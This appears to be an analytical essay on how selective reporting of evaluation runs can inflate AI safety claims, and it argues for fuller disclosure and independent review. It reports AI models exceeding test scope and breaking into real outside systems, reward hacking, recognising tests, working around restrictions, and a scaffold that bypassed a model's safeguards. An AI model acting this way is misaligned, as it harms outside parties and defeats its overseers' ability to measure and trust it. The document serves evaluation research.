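| The new model is safer than the last | It scored better in one comparison | It scored better by more than picking among this many runs would explain | It failed less often than a named older model, by 0.5 to 2.5 points |
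| The model cannot do a dangerous task | It failed in one run | It failed in at least one of 20 runs | It failed in all 20 runs, with these tools and this budget |
| The model does not tend to misbehave | One run was clean | At least one of 43 runs was clean | It misbehaved in at most a stated share of the runs that gave it the chance |
| No hazard category is worse than before | One comparison raised no alarm | At least one of five comparisons raised no alarm | No category's failure rate rose by 2 points or more on these requests |

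Disclosing the number of runs helps with the first two claims, because a reader can use it to correct a rate or a difference. It adds almost nothing to the other three, which are claims that something doesn't happen at all, because if a paper reports one clean run out of 20, the other 19 could all have been bad.

### The failure rate is below a limit

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 3% harmful answers and reports a run with 5 harmful answers to 500 requests. If the true rate were 3%, a single run would produce 5 or fewer only about 0.25% of the time. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can still work out that the result is significant at the 5% level after correction for up to 20 runs. If the developer discloses that it made exactly 20, the corrected p-value is 0.049, which is just low enough to support the claim, provided that the runs differed only by chance.

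The complete record could make the claim much stronger. If the 20 runs contain 200 harmful answers in 10,000, and the answers are independent, the rate is 2.0% and the 95% upper confidence bound is just over 2.2%. The reported run had a lower rate by luck, but the model is still well under the limit. In the earlier case of 14 harmful answers in 500, the complete record refuted the claim because the 20 runs averaged 4.0%.

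### The new model is safer than the last

Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

A developer comparing two models can choose which score to report for each. If it reports the best of five runs for the new model and the worst of five for the old one, the new model will appear about 2 points better in the invented test even if the two are identical. Readers therefore need to know how many times the developer ran the test on each model.

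A record of individual answers allows a paired comparison, which can support a claim that the published percentages alone don't. Suppose the old model fails on 60 of 1,000 requests and the new one fails on 45. Based on those totals alone, the difference is not significant (p = 0.13). If the logs show that both models failed on 40 of the same requests, the paired comparison gives a p-value of 0.004 and an improvement of between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

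Whether a model is "safer than the last model" also depends on which older model it is compared with. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The developer should name the older model in the claim, and ideally choose it before the test.

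### The model cannot do a dangerous task

If a developer publishes one failed run out of 20, the other 19 may have succeeded. The claim that the model can't do the task becomes much stronger if the developer can show that the published run was the most successful of the 20, because that means all 20 failed. Even so, the developer can justifiably claim only that the model did not succeed with the tools and budget it had.

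Full transcripts can strengthen a claim that a model has limited ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A developer that wants its model to look harmless has a motive to disqualify successes, so the record should list each disqualified success and the reason.

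A fuller record can also refute a safety claim. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that tested only at 10 million tokens could have repeated the exercises many times without finding this out. OpenAI advises testers to describe such a result as a lower bound on ability.

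The claim also needs a definition of the dangerous task that a reader can check. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes results from a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk. He objects that readers can't tell what score would have reached it, a problem that publishing more scores wouldn't solve.

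### The model does not tend to misbehave

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

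Misbehaviour occurred in 21% of the 43 runs, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. A tester who saw only three of these runs, picked at random, would have had a 48% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the institute had published one clean run and disclosed that it came from a set of 43, readers could have ruled out only misbehaviour rates above 99.9%. If all 43 runs had been clean, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate would have been about 7%.

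In another case, a fuller record first weakened a claim and then strengthened a revised one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while assembling material to share with METR.

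Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This supports a count of four much better than the first search supported a count of three.

The strength of the claim depends on how reliably the search detects incidents. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could test its search better by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

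Dividing 4 by 481 million would not give a useful rate of misbehaviour either, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. All 43 of the institute's runs, by contrast, had internet access. For this kind of claim, a record should show how many runs gave the model a real chance to misbehave. Otherwise a developer can make misbehaviour look rare by adding routine transcripts.

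The incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to low in its September system card. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### No hazard category is worse than before

This is a demanding claim, and Anthropic did not make it for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that in long conversations the model handled biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Its election integrity results were slightly lower but "within the margin of error", which does not show that they were no worse.

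A developer can easily fake the claim that no category got worse by repeating the comparison. In the earlier example of 12 categories with 200 requests each, the failure rate in one category had doubled from 4% to 8%. Testing each category at the 5% significance level gives a single comparison a 27% chance of raising no alarm. If the developer makes five independent comparisons, it has an 80% chance of getting at least one without alarms, and it can publish only that one. Pooling all five would detect the doubling about 98% of the time.

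The same five runs can support an honest claim. If each model gives 8 harmful answers to 200 requests in one run of a category, their scores are identical, but the new model's true rate could still be up to 3.2 points higher. If five runs give a total of 40 harmful answers for the old model and 42 for the new one, that limit falls to 1.7 points, which is below a 2-point margin. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and it applies only to the requests in the test. The developer needs a result like this in every category.

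### What more attempts cannot repair

The essay experiment showed that repetition doesn't remove a judge's bias, and a complete record doesn't either. If a judge misses 40% of harmful answers, a true failure rate of 5% looks like about 3% in every run. After 20 runs of 500 requests, the 95% interval would be 2.7% to 3.3%. Other errors can also affect every run in the same way.

The test itself may be the problem. Batalis gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed, and repeating the test doesn't change that. Some tasks have missing files or wrong reference answers, and a model will fail these however capable it is. If the tasks have leaked into the training data, the model may succeed from memory every time.

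Testers can also fail to draw out all that a model can do, which is called weak elicitation. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's hacking exercises when its scaffold used compaction, which preserves the information the model needs during a long task, so every run without compaction would understate its ability. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts built a custom scaffold that reused one way around the safeguards throughout a conversation. According to OpenAI, this attack worked across all the harmful hacking requests it had supplied. Nobody could have predicted that from a record of failed attacks with simple prompts, however long.

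The hardest shared error to rule out is that the model recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect this awareness to a specific choice the model made.

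| Model | Share of audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These percentages come from a judge's scores on audit scenarios, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. cheema also finds the card's wording confusing and complains that it gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Awareness could have made the model behave better or worse.

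As a rough illustration, suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, none of them among the 43% that awareness influenced. An analyst can treat those 43% like missing answers. If the model would otherwise have behaved in them as it did in the rest, the rate is 1 in 57, or 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all of them, the rate is 44%. The second figure is an extreme, and nothing suggests that the truth is close to it, but auditing ten times as many transcripts would not narrow the gap between the two.

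Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by telling it that high scores might get its abilities removed or its release blocked. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a safety test, compared with 0% in the versions without the incentive. As OpenAI notes, the result is reassuring, but readers shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Readers can at least see from the control samples that the incentive itself gave the test away. A developer could go further by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test and publishing the difference in behaviour.

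Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### What current guidance asks for

Neither OpenAI nor the international measurement network asks testers to publish every attempt. In its playbook, OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the exact system, the scaffold, the budget and the checks for problems such as reward hacking. The budget includes the number of attempts and retries, so a report that follows the playbook would disclose something close to k for each task, but it could omit complete runs that the tester discarded. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model tends to misbehave.

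AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all tests. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly gets an interval from 74% to 89%, which allows for a different choice of similar questions. Readers can't tell from this interval whether the 83 was the best of several runs. The network's guide to running tests, discussed earlier, recommends keeping a record of discarded settings. That record would help, but evaluators could keep it without publishing it.

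The network says its advice is consistent with NIST AI 800-2, the US institute's guide to automated tests. Some developers also have legal obligations. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's law on frontier AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format that combines information about a model, a test and the runs behind a score. The framework covers pilots and commitments made before a run, but the cards leave these to linked documents such as preregistrations. Testers don't have to fill in every field. A card could therefore be useful without showing how many runs the developer made.

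Published results fall short of even these modest requests. Reuel and colleagues applied their format to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to compare a developer's score with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in setup could explain many of these gaps, and so could selective reporting, but too little information has been published to tell.

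Developers publish some behaviour that their headline scores don't capture. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says it wants to publish such reports more often, separately from its system cards. These reports make the public record more complete, but readers can't work out from a set of examples how many runs contained nothing unusual.

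### Objections to disclosing everything

Documentation takes time, and Reuel and colleagues point out that new forms and checklists duplicate work across teams and that few organisations have adopted earlier ones. Their remedy is to fill in the cards automatically from existing sources. This should work for records of attempts too, since testing software already logs each run. Publishing a list of runs, scores and exclusions would take little work. Reading the transcripts takes far more, though Anthropic's two-stage search suggests that software can do most of it. In that search, only 2% of the 481 million transcripts needed the closer review.

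A stronger objection is that some details are dangerous to publish. A record of every attempt to break a model's safeguards would show attackers which methods work, and developers could train on the test requests if they were public. The AAIMES Network therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the full details of any weakness. This answers most of the objection, because the number of attempts and their scores rarely help an attacker, and the developer can file the prompts and transcripts confidentially.

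Confidential filing works only if someone independent reads the files. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because of the risk of misuse and the need to protect commercial secrets. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

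METR's reviews of the August Risk Report show how much the terms of review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. A reviewer who sees only the report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but can't find a run that it leaves out.

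METR also had extensive non-public data for its review of another part of the same report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews show that a company can give a reviewer non-public data and still face public disagreement, but they covered different subjects, so they don't show how much the extra access mattered.

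Readers also need to know whether withheld information affected an auditor's conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor could make a similar statement about runs, such as "we saw logs of 31 runs, and the 11 that the developer left out would not change the result".

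Even a developer's answers to a list of questions can help. In 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's tests of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A checklist relies on the developer's honesty, but a false answer to a direct question is riskier for a company than silence. Preparing for an audit can also expose gaps, as when Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

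Some developers may reasonably worry that critics will misread exploratory runs, since a complete record lets critics select scores as freely as the developer could. In the invented test, the highest of 20 scores averages about 5.7%, so a hostile reader could quote that figure for a model whose true rate is 4%. If the developer labels each run before it starts and publishes the pooled result next to the individual scores, such a quotation would be easy to rebut. Withholding the runs would still let the developer choose which scores to report.

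A developer that must prove its model's failure rate is below a limit has a reason to test more, even if every bad run becomes public. If the true rate is 2%, one run of 500 requests has only a 33% chance of proving that the rate is below 3%. With four runs on fresh requests, the chance rises to about 88%. This weighs against the remaining objection to disclosure, which is that it may encourage developers to test less because making fewer runs is the easiest way to avoid bad ones.

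The incentive to test less is much harder to counter in tests of dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, where less testing means fewer unwelcome discoveries. Publishing the number of attempts helps a little, since readers can see if "no incidents" comes from only three runs, but it doesn't make developers run more. That would take a minimum amount of testing set by someone other than the developer, or independent testers who decide how many runs to make. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency. Such an agency could set the minimum and receive the complete record.
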